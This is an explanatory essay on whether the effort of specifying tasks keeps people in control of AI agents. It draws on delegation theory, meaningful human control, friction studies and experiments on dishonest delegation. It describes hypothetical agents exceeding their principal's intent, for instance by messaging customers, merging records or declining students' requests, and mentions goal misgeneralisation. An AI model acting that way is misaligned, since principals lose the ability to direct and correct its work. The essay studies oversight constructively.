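# Specification effort as the price of human control over AI agents

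## What it takes to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages, to carry out a task for someone. That person first has to describe the task, and describing it well takes time and thought. One view is that this effort keeps people in charge of the agent's work, so a product that removes it is more convenient but less safe. The opposing view is that when describing a task takes too much effort, people give the agent a goal without limits and lose more control than the effort protected.

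Both sides rely on ideas from ordinary delegation between people. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The principal's specification states the goal, the limits and what counts as done. It may include decomposition, which means splitting the goal into smaller tasks to assign and check separately. The specification burden is the time, thought and knowledge the principal needs to produce the specification. The agent's scope is the set of actions, resources and decisions that the principal authorises. In a scoped delegation, the principal states the scope. In an open-ended mandate, the principal states a goal but not the scope, and the agent chooses the sub-goals and the means.

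### One task at three levels of detail

Suppose the owner of a small boiler-servicing firm wants to move three thousand customer records from an old database to a new system. The new system charges by the number of contacts it holds and sends each new contact a welcome message unless someone switches that off. She can give an agent the job in one sentence, "Move our customer records to the new system."

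She can also write a paragraph telling the agent that every customer who has bought something in the past seven years should be in the new system by Friday, with address and service history. The agent may not delete anything from the old database, message any customer, or spend money beyond the firm's present plan. The job is finished when the totals match and twenty records she picks at random agree in every field.

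Or she can split the job up. The agent makes a backup and lists the records that look like duplicates, and she goes through the list. It imports fifty records, and she compares them with the originals. Then it imports the rest, and she checks the totals. It drafts a notice to customers, which she corrects and sends. She shuts down the old database herself.

| Decision | One sentence | Goal, limits and a test | Checked steps |
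|---|---|---|---|
| What to delete | The agent decides whether to merge duplicates, drop incomplete records or empty the old database | The owner rules out deletion and says which customers to move; the agent decides which of two duplicates is current | The owner settles each duplicate and closes the old database; the agent decides what looks like a duplicate |
| Whom to notify | The agent decides whether customers or staff hear about the move, and in what words | The owner rules out messages to customers; the agent decides whether to tell the staff | The owner settles the text and the recipients; the agent writes the draft |
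| What to spend | The agent decides whether to buy a larger plan or a conversion tool | The owner sets the limit at nothing; the agent works out how to manage within it | The owner sets a limit for each step and rules on any purchase after the trial import; the agent chooses among free tools |

If the owner gives the agent only the single sentence, she makes one decision and the agent makes the rest, possibly without any sign to her that there was something to decide. The paragraph takes her perhaps a quarter of an hour and the checked steps a good part of her week, and typing is the smallest part of the work. To forbid the welcome messages by name, she has to know that the new system sends them, which she would learn only from its manual or an earlier mishap. Her general rule against messages to customers does cover them, provided the agent recognises that it applies. Even the most detailed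 version relies on the agent's judgement in places, because she rules on every duplicate in the list but the agent drew up the list. To enforce a written limit, she would have to restrict what the agent can do, for example by withholding the firm's card details or giving it an account that cannot delete anything.

### Specifying, approving and checking

Handing a task to an AI agent takes three kinds of effort that people often treat as one when they talk about human oversight. Specification comes before the work, when the person decides what should happen and what must not. Approval comes during the work, when many agents pause before an action and show an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow that action. Checking comes at the end, when the person compares the result with what she wanted.

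Specifying a task, approving the agent's actions and checking its work can each happen without the others. The owner who wrote one sentence of instructions may get forty requests to run commands in an afternoon, and she can approve them all without ever deciding what should happen to lapsed customers. Her attention is also likely to decline as the requests pile up, an effect called approval fatigue. The owner who wrote a paragraph might get no requests and still have settled most of what she cares about. Checking afterward lets an owner restore a wrongly merged record from the old database, but it comes too late for some mistakes, such as sending three thousand welcome messages that she can't recall.

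Most data on how people use agents concern approval, but the argument about control concerns specification. Approvals are easier to measure because clicks are logged and the time users spend thinking about their instructions is not. If users of a coding agent let more and more actions through without looking, a count of approvals can't show whether they have given up deciding or have already decided everything important in their instructions. The word "friction" adds to the confusion because it covers any effort or delay that an interface or a rule puts between a wish and its execution, whether by design or by accident. An approval prompt and a form that makes the owner state a spending limit are both friction, but only the form gets her to decide something in advance.

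### What people write for an agent that will work alone

Specification matters most when the agent works for hours without supervision. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary sees the answer in seconds and can rephrase the request, but when the result arrives the next day, the person has to foresee misunderstandings before the work begins. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what people write in that situation. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all with long experience of AI tools such as coding assistants. Each participant chose a project that would occupy a new team member for a few months and wrote two documents describing it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI that could run code, search the internet and write documents. Participants had twenty minutes for each document and then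 explained their choices in an interview. The order of the documents varied from person to person.

Both documents gave the reasons for the project, its goals and success criteria, the milestones, and some arrangement for checking in, and both left room for ambitious hopes and open questions. The documents for the AI were about twice as long, averaging 346 words against 175 for those written for a colleague, although lengths varied a great deal within each group. The study's title likens the colleague's document to a compass, which gives a direction and leaves the person free to find a way, and the AI's to railway tracks, which fix the route.

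These tracks took three forms. All 16 participants specified the outputs; one required a five-act structure for the stories a script-writing assistant would help produce. Half specified which sources to use. A man planning a home renovation listed the city's building and planning departments, the history of the local codes, and social media posts by people who had done the same. Many also wrote rules for when the AI had to stop and report. A researcher who wanted a literature review told it to wait for her approval of the search criteria before searching.

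Participants explained all this by saying they expected the AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss the point, or to "steamroll" ahead where a colleague would stop and ask. One imagined telling an AI to use a database and getting a sophisticated one that his team would struggle to maintain. He thought a colleague would have known to choose something simple. Petridis and colleagues did not have an AI carry out any of the instructions, so the study shows what experienced users believe an agent needs to be told, but not whether telling it would have helped. The participants said their documents felt complete, but twenty minutes seems very little time to specify several months of work, and writers may find it hard to see gaps in their own specifications.

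For the dispute about control, the contents of these documents matter more than their length. Most of what the participants wrote protects the quality of the work. The components common to both documents and the three types of track have no heading for what the AI may spend, delete or disclose, which is where the owner of the boiler firm has most to lose. The rules for stopping come closest, because they return decisions to the person, but participants were mainly worried about wasted work and keeping up with a fast collaborator. This may be because the projects were mostly research and design, where an agent could do little damage. Petridis and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample is narrow, and that people without technical training who distrust AI just as much might give it informal instructions or avoid delegating to it altogether.

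They also suggest that a compass may be enough for work whose errors are immediately obvious and easy to correct, such as reformatting a large dataset. In the boiler firm's job, converting addresses from one format to another is work of this kind, but writing to customers is not.

### Control, and at what level

Whether a longer specification gives the owner more control depends on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers writing about loss of control to AI seldom explain what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that someone desires. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and nobody who plays fair controls a lottery win, because they can't reliably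 bring it about.

The definition covers more than explicit instructions, since Chin and colleagues allow goals to be vague or to show only in how someone behaves. The owner who never mentioned messages may well have had the goal of not pestering her customers, and an agent that pesters them reduces her control without breaking any instruction. The agent does not have to gain the control she loses, since disruption is enough.

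Goals also have levels. Chin and colleagues place a person's or an organisation's ideals at the top, followed by broad, long-term strategic goals, the tactical goals that support them, and the operational goals that carry out the tactics. For the boiler firm, keeping its customers is a strategic goal, having a working records system before winter is a tactical goal, and merging two entries for the same household is an operational goal.

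Let the function *f*(*g*, *s*) return "yes" if a goal *g* is plausible and a system *s*, such as a thermostat, a workforce or an AI agent, can reliably bring it about. Someone controls *g* if she has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". Because the test applies to one goal at a time, she can control *g* without controlling *h*, even if *h* is a sub-goal of *g*. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that controls whether its parcels arrive on time but lets its drivers decide how to drive and unload the truck. Likewise, the owner of the boiler firm can control the move without controlling which of two phone numbers is kept.

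According to Chin and colleagues, being in control means being able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change, so human control includes being able to change or stop the work. The system must observe its surroundings, decide and intervene in a loop. It must also have enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole.

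Capacity and fit often conflict, because the rules that keep a subordinate in line also limit how the subordinate can respond to the unexpected. If the new system rejects every record that lacks a postcode, an agent with strict instructions may stop on Thursday night with half the records moved, while an agent with a free hand may fill in guessed postcodes. The example supports both defenders and opponents of specification. Chin and colleagues connect the conflict between capacity and fit to what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox: to keep control of a high-level goal, one may have to give up some control at lower levels, as when a manager lets specialists find their own solution to a complex problem.

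This definition covers whether people get what they want, but not who is responsible for the result. Responsibility has been a major concern in the debate about autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners speak of "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops that phrase into a philosophical account. It argues that a human presence is not enough. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but may control nothing important, because she lacks the information or the options to affect what happens. Meaningful control has to meet two conditions, which the paper calls tracking and tracing.

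Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did this very well, but by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent that removes the records of every customer without a recent purchase could go wrong in the same way. It might remove exactly the records the owner wants gone this year, but next year remove those of a household in the middle of a warranty dispute.

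Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that tracing requires at least one person who can understand what the system is capable of and who appreciates their moral responsibility for what it does. This person need not be the user. The reasons that the system tracks need not be the user's either, and may belong to designers or legislators. An agent that refuses to erase invoices because its developers built it to respect the law on keeping accounts may be under meaningful human control even as it frustrates its principal. Anyone who claims that specification keeps people in charge therefore needs to say which people.

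Kozlovski also points out a gap in the account: reasons do not always favour one option over another. If the owner moves her records on a weekday, her engineers lose an afternoon's work, and if she moves them at the weekend, she loses her Sunday. She may have no stronger reason for one than for the other. An agent that responds perfectly to her reasons still has to pick a day, and it is hard to say that its choice tracks anything. Better inference about what she wants will not help, because there is nothing further to infer. She has to choose, either in the specification or when the agent asks.

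### The unread contract and the shipowner

The effort a person puts into specifying a task can be a poor measure of their control over the agent, as two familiar cases show.

A tenant signs a forty-page office lease without reading it. The lease is a thorough specification, since it sets out every power that either side has, and his signature approves them all. By the definition of Chin and colleagues, he controls the goal he set, because he gets the office. He doesn't control the lower-level matters that the lease settles, such as whether it renews itself for another five years, yet five more years of rent could ruin his business. The lease also does badly on tracking, because the landlord's lawyer would have written the same terms whatever the tenant's reasons were. If the tenant's own solicitor had drafted it after an hour's conversation with him, the terms could have followed his reasons,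 even though he still wouldn't have read them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin must accept the blame for the outcome, because he knew what sort of method he was relying on. They also hold that a pilot ought to check his cockpit systems before he depends on them, so that blame for a later accident can be traced to a check he skipped. By the same reasoning, the tenant is responsible for the lease. But tracing requires the same person to have both understanding and responsibility, and here the landlord's lawyer understands the lease while the tenant is responsible for it. An owner who lets an agent draft its own instructions and then approves them unread would be in much the same position as the tenant. She would have a specification that took her almost no effort, but she would have decided very little of what is in it.

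Suppose a shipowner tells a captain to carry grain to Rotterdam and says nothing about the route. Her instruction is very short, yet she seems to have all the control she needs. The grain arrives, the captain steers around storms without asking, and she can radio a different port halfway through the voyage. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) gives a general reason, which is that control in the sense of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven depends mainly on how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, and much less on direct operation. The tracing condition is also met, since the captain understands the ship and knows that he answers for it.

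The shipowner can keep control without specifying much herself because others have already done much of the specifying. Maritime law, the captain's training and the customs of the trade already set out what he may and may not do on the way. Similarly, the man with the renovation project in the study by Petridis and colleagues said he would not list the city offices to visit for a person he had hired, because he would expect that person to know them. How much of this background an AI agent brings to a task is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between merging duplicates and writing to customers.

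The level of a decision can also change during the work. Chin and colleagues remark that finding food, normally an operational goal, becomes a strategic one in a crisis. Suppose armed groups begin firing on merchant ships from a coast along the usual route to Rotterdam. The choice of route then affects the insurance, the lives of the crew and perhaps the survival of the company, and the owner never meant to leave such a choice to the captain. She keeps control only if the captain sees that the decision has become hers and calls her. The boiler firm's owner, who gave her agent a single sentence, depends on it in the same way. Her sentence doesn't tell the agent to stop if it finds that the import is about to send three thousand messages, so it has to recognise for itself that the decision is hers.

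## The argument that the effort of specifying keeps people in charge

The case for making people specify their tasks starts from the gaps that a short instruction leaves. It has five premises:

1. Whoever fills the gaps in a goal makes the decisions.
2. Specifying a task makes the principal fill the gaps herself.
3. Having to state a goal makes her think it through.
4. The specification gives her a standard by which to judge the result.
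5. The cost of specifying limits how much she hands over.

If all five are true, a product that spares people the work of specifying also takes decisions away from them, even when it completes every task.

Different writers defend different premises of this argument, and most defend only one or two. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) come closest to the whole argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They think nobody can oversee a busy agent just by watching it, because reviewing every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing only the overall pattern reveals harm after it has happened. So the principal must do part of the oversight beforehand, by writing what the paper calls a normative agenda. This specifies the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh where no rule settles the case, and when it must hand a decision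 back. Afterwards the principal compares the record of the work with the agenda and revises the agenda for next time.

Baum and colleagues defend the claims about gaps, filling them and judging the result, but they do not claim that the effort does any good in itself. They accept that such a demanding scheme will fail if the principal gets no support, and they want tools that reduce the effort. But they insist that institutions treat the time and attention the scheme requires as non-negotiable.

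Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a broader claim, that risks to people grow as users give up control. They rank systems by what the software decides. At the lowest level, a model only processes text and people control everything. At higher levels, the model chooses which path a program follows, then how its functions run, then whether to carry on to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Each higher level involves less input from the user and less code from the developer. Mitchell and colleagues reason from research, product descriptions and news reports, and do not measure harm at each level. They also do not say that the effort of giving input protects anyone. Their closing example of human control is about people checking what computers report. In 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000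 Soviet missiles on their way to North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

One test separates the value of a specification's content from the value of the work that goes into it. Suppose the owner of the boiler firm opens the new system and finds the instruction box already filled with the exact paragraph she would have taken fifteen minutes to write. If she presses the button, has she lost any control?

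*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that as automation spreads, people's agency may depend less on approving each action and more on authority over objectives, boundaries and ways of intervening. The owner seems to have the same authority over all of these whether or not she worked hard on the wording. It is partly true, then, that the premises about gaps, filling them and judging the result need only the written specification, while the premises about thinking and volume need the effort of writing it.

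### Who fills the gaps

No specification covers every situation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) attributes this to the limits of human reason, since no user can say in advance what would be safe in every case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the problem to legislation, where people who want to get around a law work hard to satisfy its letter but not its spirit. An agent may likewise pursue an under-specified goal in a way nobody intended.

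Some of the gaps an agent fills do not matter to the principal. When the agent picks a date format for the imported records, the owner would only be annoyed if it asked her. The premise concerns decisions she would want to make if she knew about them. People do seem to draw this line, since participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much of the work an AI should do separately from where authority over consequential decisions should stay. People may be worse at noticing who has shaped a goal. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of real conversation logs that credits the AI model with between 11 and 26 per cent of the contributions that shaped the goal. The paper takes this as a sign that users overestimate their own share.

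Contracts are always incomplete, so economists ask who holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't mention. Assigning these rights takes less effort than filling every gap. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* applies the idea to AI agents. It would leave agents the decisions that are urgent and local, such as swerving to avoid a collision, that need heavy calculation, that are routine and have a clear measure of success, or that depend on information only the agent has at the time. People would keep long-term strategy, new problems that call for value judgments, and decisions with serious or irreversible safety risks.

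The owner could do much of this in one line: "If something isn't covered here and it costs money, deletes a record or reaches a customer, ask me." The line takes seconds to write, and an agent that follows it will ask her about the decisions where she has the most to lose, including those about welcome messages. She may have needed twenty years in business to learn which three things to name, but she has already done that work.

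In the test case, the automatically produced paragraph settles the same questions as the one she would have written, and the agent behaves the same way. Whether she made the decisions depends on where the paragraph came from. Suppose she decided last spring to move seven years of customer records, and the software copied the figure from her notes. She made that decision, and the copying saved her some typing. Suppose instead that a language model guessed seven years from the habits of similar firms, and she approved the paragraph without noticing the figure. The model made that decision, and its guess happened to match what she wanted. If she had had an unusual reason for wanting ten years, she would still have got seven. On a question where she had no view, such as whether to move the records on a weekday or a Sunday, there was no preference for the guess to match.

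So the premise that specifying makes the principal fill the gaps holds only if she makes a choice, which takes much less than a quarter of an hour of writing. She can do it with a one-word answer to a good question, but not by approving something unread, as the tenant did when he signed his lease.

Writing instructions does seem to prompt choices of this kind. One participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues felt that a list of instructions to an AI had a sort of "finality", so she made the AI stop for her approval. Participants also found themselves writing passages telling the AI where it could explore freely, which meant deciding which gaps to leave open. Stating an instruction openly may also make people more reluctant to ask for something dishonest. Researchers have tested this possibility with games of chance.

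A principal who fills a gap in her instructions may fill it badly, however, because she lacks the agent's knowledge. Suppose the owner tells the agent to treat two records as duplicates whenever the phone numbers match. A letting agency gave its office number for all forty of its flats, so the agent merges forty boilers into one record. An agent left to decide for itself would probably have compared the addresses. The owner's rule defeated the goal she cared about, so by Chin and colleagues' definition she has less control than if she had left the decision to the agent.

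This objection is sound when the principal is choosing between means she doesn't understand. It is much weaker when she is deciding what she wants, because no agent is an expert on whether she would rather lose a Sunday or an afternoon's work. But she can't always tell which kind of choice she is making. For example, a matching rule can look like a technical detail and still erase a tenant's service history.

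*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that control can fail even when people specify their goals perfectly, through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns in training to pursue something other than the intended goal. Stating limits also doesn't ensure that agents keep to them, so the argument for specifying has to assume that they mostly do.

### A standard set beforehand

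Baum and colleagues illustrate the use of a written standard with an agent that handles the correspondence of a woman who leads a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies and declines low-priority meetings, processing dozens of items an hour. Over one week it declines several students' requests for supervision. Each refusal makes sense on its own, because students tend to ask at short notice and the slots have already gone to journalists and collaborators. She would reject this pattern, since mentoring is among her main duties, but she could not see it from any single refusal.

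If she had put "protect time for students" in the agenda, she could have counted the agent's refusals and judged them by that standard. Setting a standard beforehand also makes it harder for her to convince herself later that the week went well enough, and it lets other people hold her to it. Baum and colleagues think a neglected student is entitled to demand an explanation from her, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent refused.

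An identical agenda that took no effort to write would serve as a standard just as well. A colleague who had no part in writing it could apply it. The principal does have to know what the agenda contains to judge a week's refusals by it, but reading a page takes far less work than writing one.

A specification that took somebody an hour to write does, however, give outsiders some evidence that a person attended to the task. They would lose that evidence if a company could generate a thousand specifications overnight without effort. Baum and colleagues concede that agendas and inspection schedules can become a show that satisfies the regulator without changing the agent's behaviour. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a related arrangement called a moral crumple zone, in which an organisation places a person in the chain of delegation merely to absorb the liability. Both are easier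 to set up when documents take no effort to produce. In these cases the effort is a signal to other people and does not give the principal more control.

The group leader also always judges by more than the written standard. In the same example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six correspondents, each time for a reason that made sense on its own. When she sees all six cases together, she discovers that her view of confidentiality is stricter than her employer requires, and that she had never written it down. Baum and colleagues expect this to happen regularly, so their agenda goes through repeated revision. To revise it well, she needs to understand the reasons behind it as well as its wording.

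### Thinking a goal through

Programmers argued about this long before they had AI agents. In the late 1970s the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote a short note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, against the hope of instructing computers in ordinary language. He thought formal notation, which many people saw as a burden imposed by the machine, was useful because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in everyday speech. Someone who writes "move our customers" may never notice that she hasn't defined a customer, but she will if she has to write the database query, because the query needs a condition that picks out customers.

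Part of what Dijkstra admired in the notation would remain even if it took no effort to write, because a correct query excludes the same nonsense whoever writes it. But an owner who is handed a finished query isn't forced to notice that she hadn't decided who counts as a customer.

Another computer scientist, Peter Naur, came closer to the test in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that a programming team's main product is its members' understanding of the problem and of why the program handles it as it does. He called this understanding a theory and held that no text can fully express it. His example was a group that took over a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, to extend it. The group had the program, full documentation and advice from the original team. The original team still saw at once that several of the new group's proposals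 were patches that ignored what the design already offered and would have spoiled it.

The second group had received an excellent text with very little effort, and its members couldn't change it well. This is only one story about programmers, told to illustrate its author's thesis, but it suggests what a principal could lack if she is given a ready-made specification. The specification works until circumstances change, and then she has to revise it without ever having worked out the reasons behind it. Being in control includes being able to reset one's goals, so she would have lost an important part of her control.

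Researchers who study the design of AI tools call useful effort of this kind positive friction. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) defines it as deliberate moves that slow an interaction to get a better long-term result, even if the user finds them unwelcome. For example, a booking system might tell a customer that it assumes he wants the town centre. Some of the paper's evidence that friction helps comes from simulated conversations. No person thinks any harder in a simulation, so the benefit there must come from the information that the questions bring out, which would be just as useful if providing it took the user no effort.

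Other writers argue that the benefit of effort is its effect on the person. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, say friction can restrain impulses, interrupt habits, prompt people to act, and make room for exploration even when it is less efficient. Specifying a task mostly interrupts a habit, by making someone look at what she had taken for granted. *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind, about creative work. A designer who sketches a layout draws a line, sees that it fails and redraws it, and over many attempts learns to tell good lines from bad ones. Getting the finished layout for free would not teach her this. But the claim concerns how people acquire judgment over years, and a principal may control a single task well with judgment she acquired elsewhere.

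The best-known early experiment on making people think is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. It tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a user's quick acceptance of an AI's advice on a decision. La Rosa and Beretta (2025), in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, list the three they tried: the user had to wait for the AI's answer, got it only as a second opinion, or had to ask for it. These reduced overreliance, which means accepting the AI's suggestion when it is wrong, but users tended to dislike the ones that worked best. None of the three made people state a goal, so the experiment bears on specification only indirectly.

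Kewenig and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, tested specification itself. They had 297 knowledge workers write two professional briefs with the help of an AI. For the first brief, 153 of the workers used an interface that responded to their opening request by generating controls, which prompted them to specify their goals and then break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. The other 144 used the same interface without those steps. Everyone used the plain version for the second brief, in the same session. About three days later, the researchers tested what the participants remembered about both topics.

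Workers who had gone through the extra steps wrote first briefs that were better organised, better framed and easier to act on. They kept this advantage in the second brief, after the steps had been removed, when they gave the AI clearer goals and split up the task better without help. They also showed better recall three days later, although Kewenig and colleagues state this result more cautiously than the others. But the workers reported more mental effort and rated the AI as less helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings would have removed the steps.

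The study compared effortful specification with less specification, but a test of the argument also needs a group that receives the same goals and steps ready-made. Without that group, the better first briefs may show only that an AI writes better from better instructions. The second briefs are stronger evidence, because the first task's instructions were no use there and the workers must have carried something over. But they might have learned as much from seeing a good example. Kewenig and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people practised cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written ones. Those people put in less effort while practising, then wrote better letters unaided than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. Kewenig and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance, and a second task in the same session can't show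 how long the new habits last.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, came closer to keeping the content fixed. Their 214 participants did writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan of the steps it would take and a draft, so no participant had to write the plan. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second considered what would happen if a key step were different, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

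Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental load. Doing both exercises brought no clear extra benefit and may have been worse than doing one. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. These results are the best evidence here that people need to think about a plan, even a good one. They are also evidence against measuring protection by effort, since the exercise that worked best was neither the most laborious nor the one people preferred. It is uncertain how far the results apply to agents, because a person can read a draft before using it, but an agent may send its messages before anyone reads them.

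People can easily spend effort badly. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 24 people wrote with chatbots that slowed them down in six different ways. The slower designs consistently increased workload, time and the feeling of owning the text, but their effect on memory varied. A tiring interface might therefore make people feel more strongly that the work is theirs without helping them know it better. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), two designers faced the same kind of friction. One used the delays for other work and found ambiguous output the most engaging, while the other experienced only wasted effort. La Rosa and Beretta add that badly designed or excessive friction can frustrate people or lose its effect as they get used to it, and that making a doctor wait for a machine's advice may be counterproductive when time is short.

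*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) draws a necessary distinction between friction that provokes analysis and friction from a poor interface, which only adds load. The owner gains nothing if she spends her quarter of an hour retyping the new system's field names, but one minute spent considering what the agent is assuming about duplicates might save the letting agency's forty records.

### How much people hand over

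When delegating a task takes time, people can delegate only so many. Let *h* be the time the owner gives her agents each week, *s* the time she needs to specify a task and *c* the time she needs to check the result. She can then hand over *h* / (*s* + *c*) tasks a week and check them all. If she has ten hours a week, and each task takes fifteen minutes to specify and five to check, that comes to 30 tasks. If specifying takes no time, the number rises to 120. But her time then no longer limits how many tasks she can hand over, and if she hands over a thousand, she can check only 12 per cent of them.

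All thousand tasks in this case have perfect specifications, and she may control each one under Chin and colleagues' definition, which applies to one goal at a time. But *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* warns that a long series of low-risk automated decisions can add up to a larger risk, as the refusals to students did. She would also find it hard to change or stop a thousand pieces of work that she can't keep in her head.

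This premise most closely resembles an argument about whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has to take some account of them, but one funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to. As AI replaces human work, people lose the protection that came from being needed, even if nobody votes to remove it.

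The effort of specifying could be a small instance of the same dependence on people. If each delegation takes an hour of someone's thought, the firm needs that person, who might object to what it is doing. The firm needs fewer people who could refuse when its instructions are generated automatically. This extends the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which is about institutions rather than instructions to agents.

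A limit that works by being tedious blocks useful work along with the rest. It discourages the owner as much from having three thousand addresses reformatted as from having three thousand customers contacted. It also burdens people with little time the most, while a large company can hire someone to write its specifications. If the worry is volume, any effective limit would do, even one that doesn't rely on effort. The owner could cap volume directly, for example at twenty customer messages a day or five agents at once. Such a cap takes a moment to set, and it can be strict for messages while leaving plenty of room for reformatting addresses.

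Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to companies that give it up, which is a reason to doubt that such caps would hold. A firm that sets its own cap faces that pressure, but effort that the technology itself requires slows down the firm's competitors too. Yet the same competition rewards any software maker who removes that effort, so the limit would last only until someone made specifying easy.

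Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the pressure would go unopposed. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the people who would notice what was happening, organise and resist. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Jedlička offers his historical parallels as illustrations, not forecasts, so they show that resistance is possible but not how likely it is. If he is right, customers tired of automated messages may force firms to adopt caps like the owner's. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, firms that adopt caps will fall behind those that don't, and customers will have less and less power to do anything about it.

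## Experiments on explicit instructions and honesty

If people hesitate to put a dishonest request into words, they should cheat more when they can get the same result without stating the request. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) tested this in 13 experiments. Some varied how explicitly people had to instruct a machine. In others, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and the researchers compared how human and AI agents carried them out.

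### Ten rolls of a die

The first two studies used a standard task from research on cheating. A participant sees the roll of a die, reports the number and earns one US cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The task treats the rolls as private, but here they appeared on a computer screen, and Köbis and colleagues note that people tend to report more honestly in this version than with a physical die. The sums are small, but other researchers have found that cheating in the task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

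In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 participants in the United States to one of four ways of reporting die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves. Some wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each face of the die. Some chose the machine's training data from three samples of reports: one truthful, one sometimes too high and one always six. Each sample showed ten rolls but only five reports, to reproduce the uncertainty of a programmer who looks at part of a dataset. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A simple program then altered the reported numbers until they added up to the total for that position.

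Study 2 repeated this with 801 participants, but those offered a machine could report the rolls themselves instead. The table gives the approximate share who stayed honest, with 95 per cent confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values for the true share). For the machine conditions, the Study 2 figures cover only the people who chose to delegate.

| Way of reporting | Honest in Study 1 | Honest in Study 2 |
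|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) |
| Writing a rule for each outcome | 75% (67–81) | 75% (67–84) |
| Choosing training data | 50% (43–60) | 50% (37–58) |
| Setting the dial | 15% (8–19) | 15% (10–25) |

The scoring may make the dial look a little worse than it is. Participants counted as honest only if they set it to the fully honest end, and someone who set it at random would land there one time in seven, or about 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the share who counted as honest. But random setting would also put only one in seven on "maximize profit", and many more chose it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a public summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated fully. Köbis and colleagues also found the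 same pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

### Getting cheating without asking for it

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call the moral cost of cheating. People pass up profitable lies partly because lying would make them look dishonest to themselves or others. A participant who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has put a lie in writing. If she instead turns a dial towards profit, she has only expressed a wish for money and the machine works out which numbers to falsify, so she can tell herself or others that she never asked for a false report.

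In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the two lead researchers, contrasts telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. The paper's examples come from business. Sellers of one program for setting rents advertised that it would pursue every opportunity to raise the price, and US authorities accused the company behind it of unlawful price-fixing. A landlord could use such a program without asking anyone to fix prices.

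*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that observers may judge a person more leniently for a bad outcome if she delegated the task to an artificial agent rather than a human. Companies could exploit this, especially since delegating to a machine does not seem to reduce credit for good outcomes as much as it reduces blame for bad ones.

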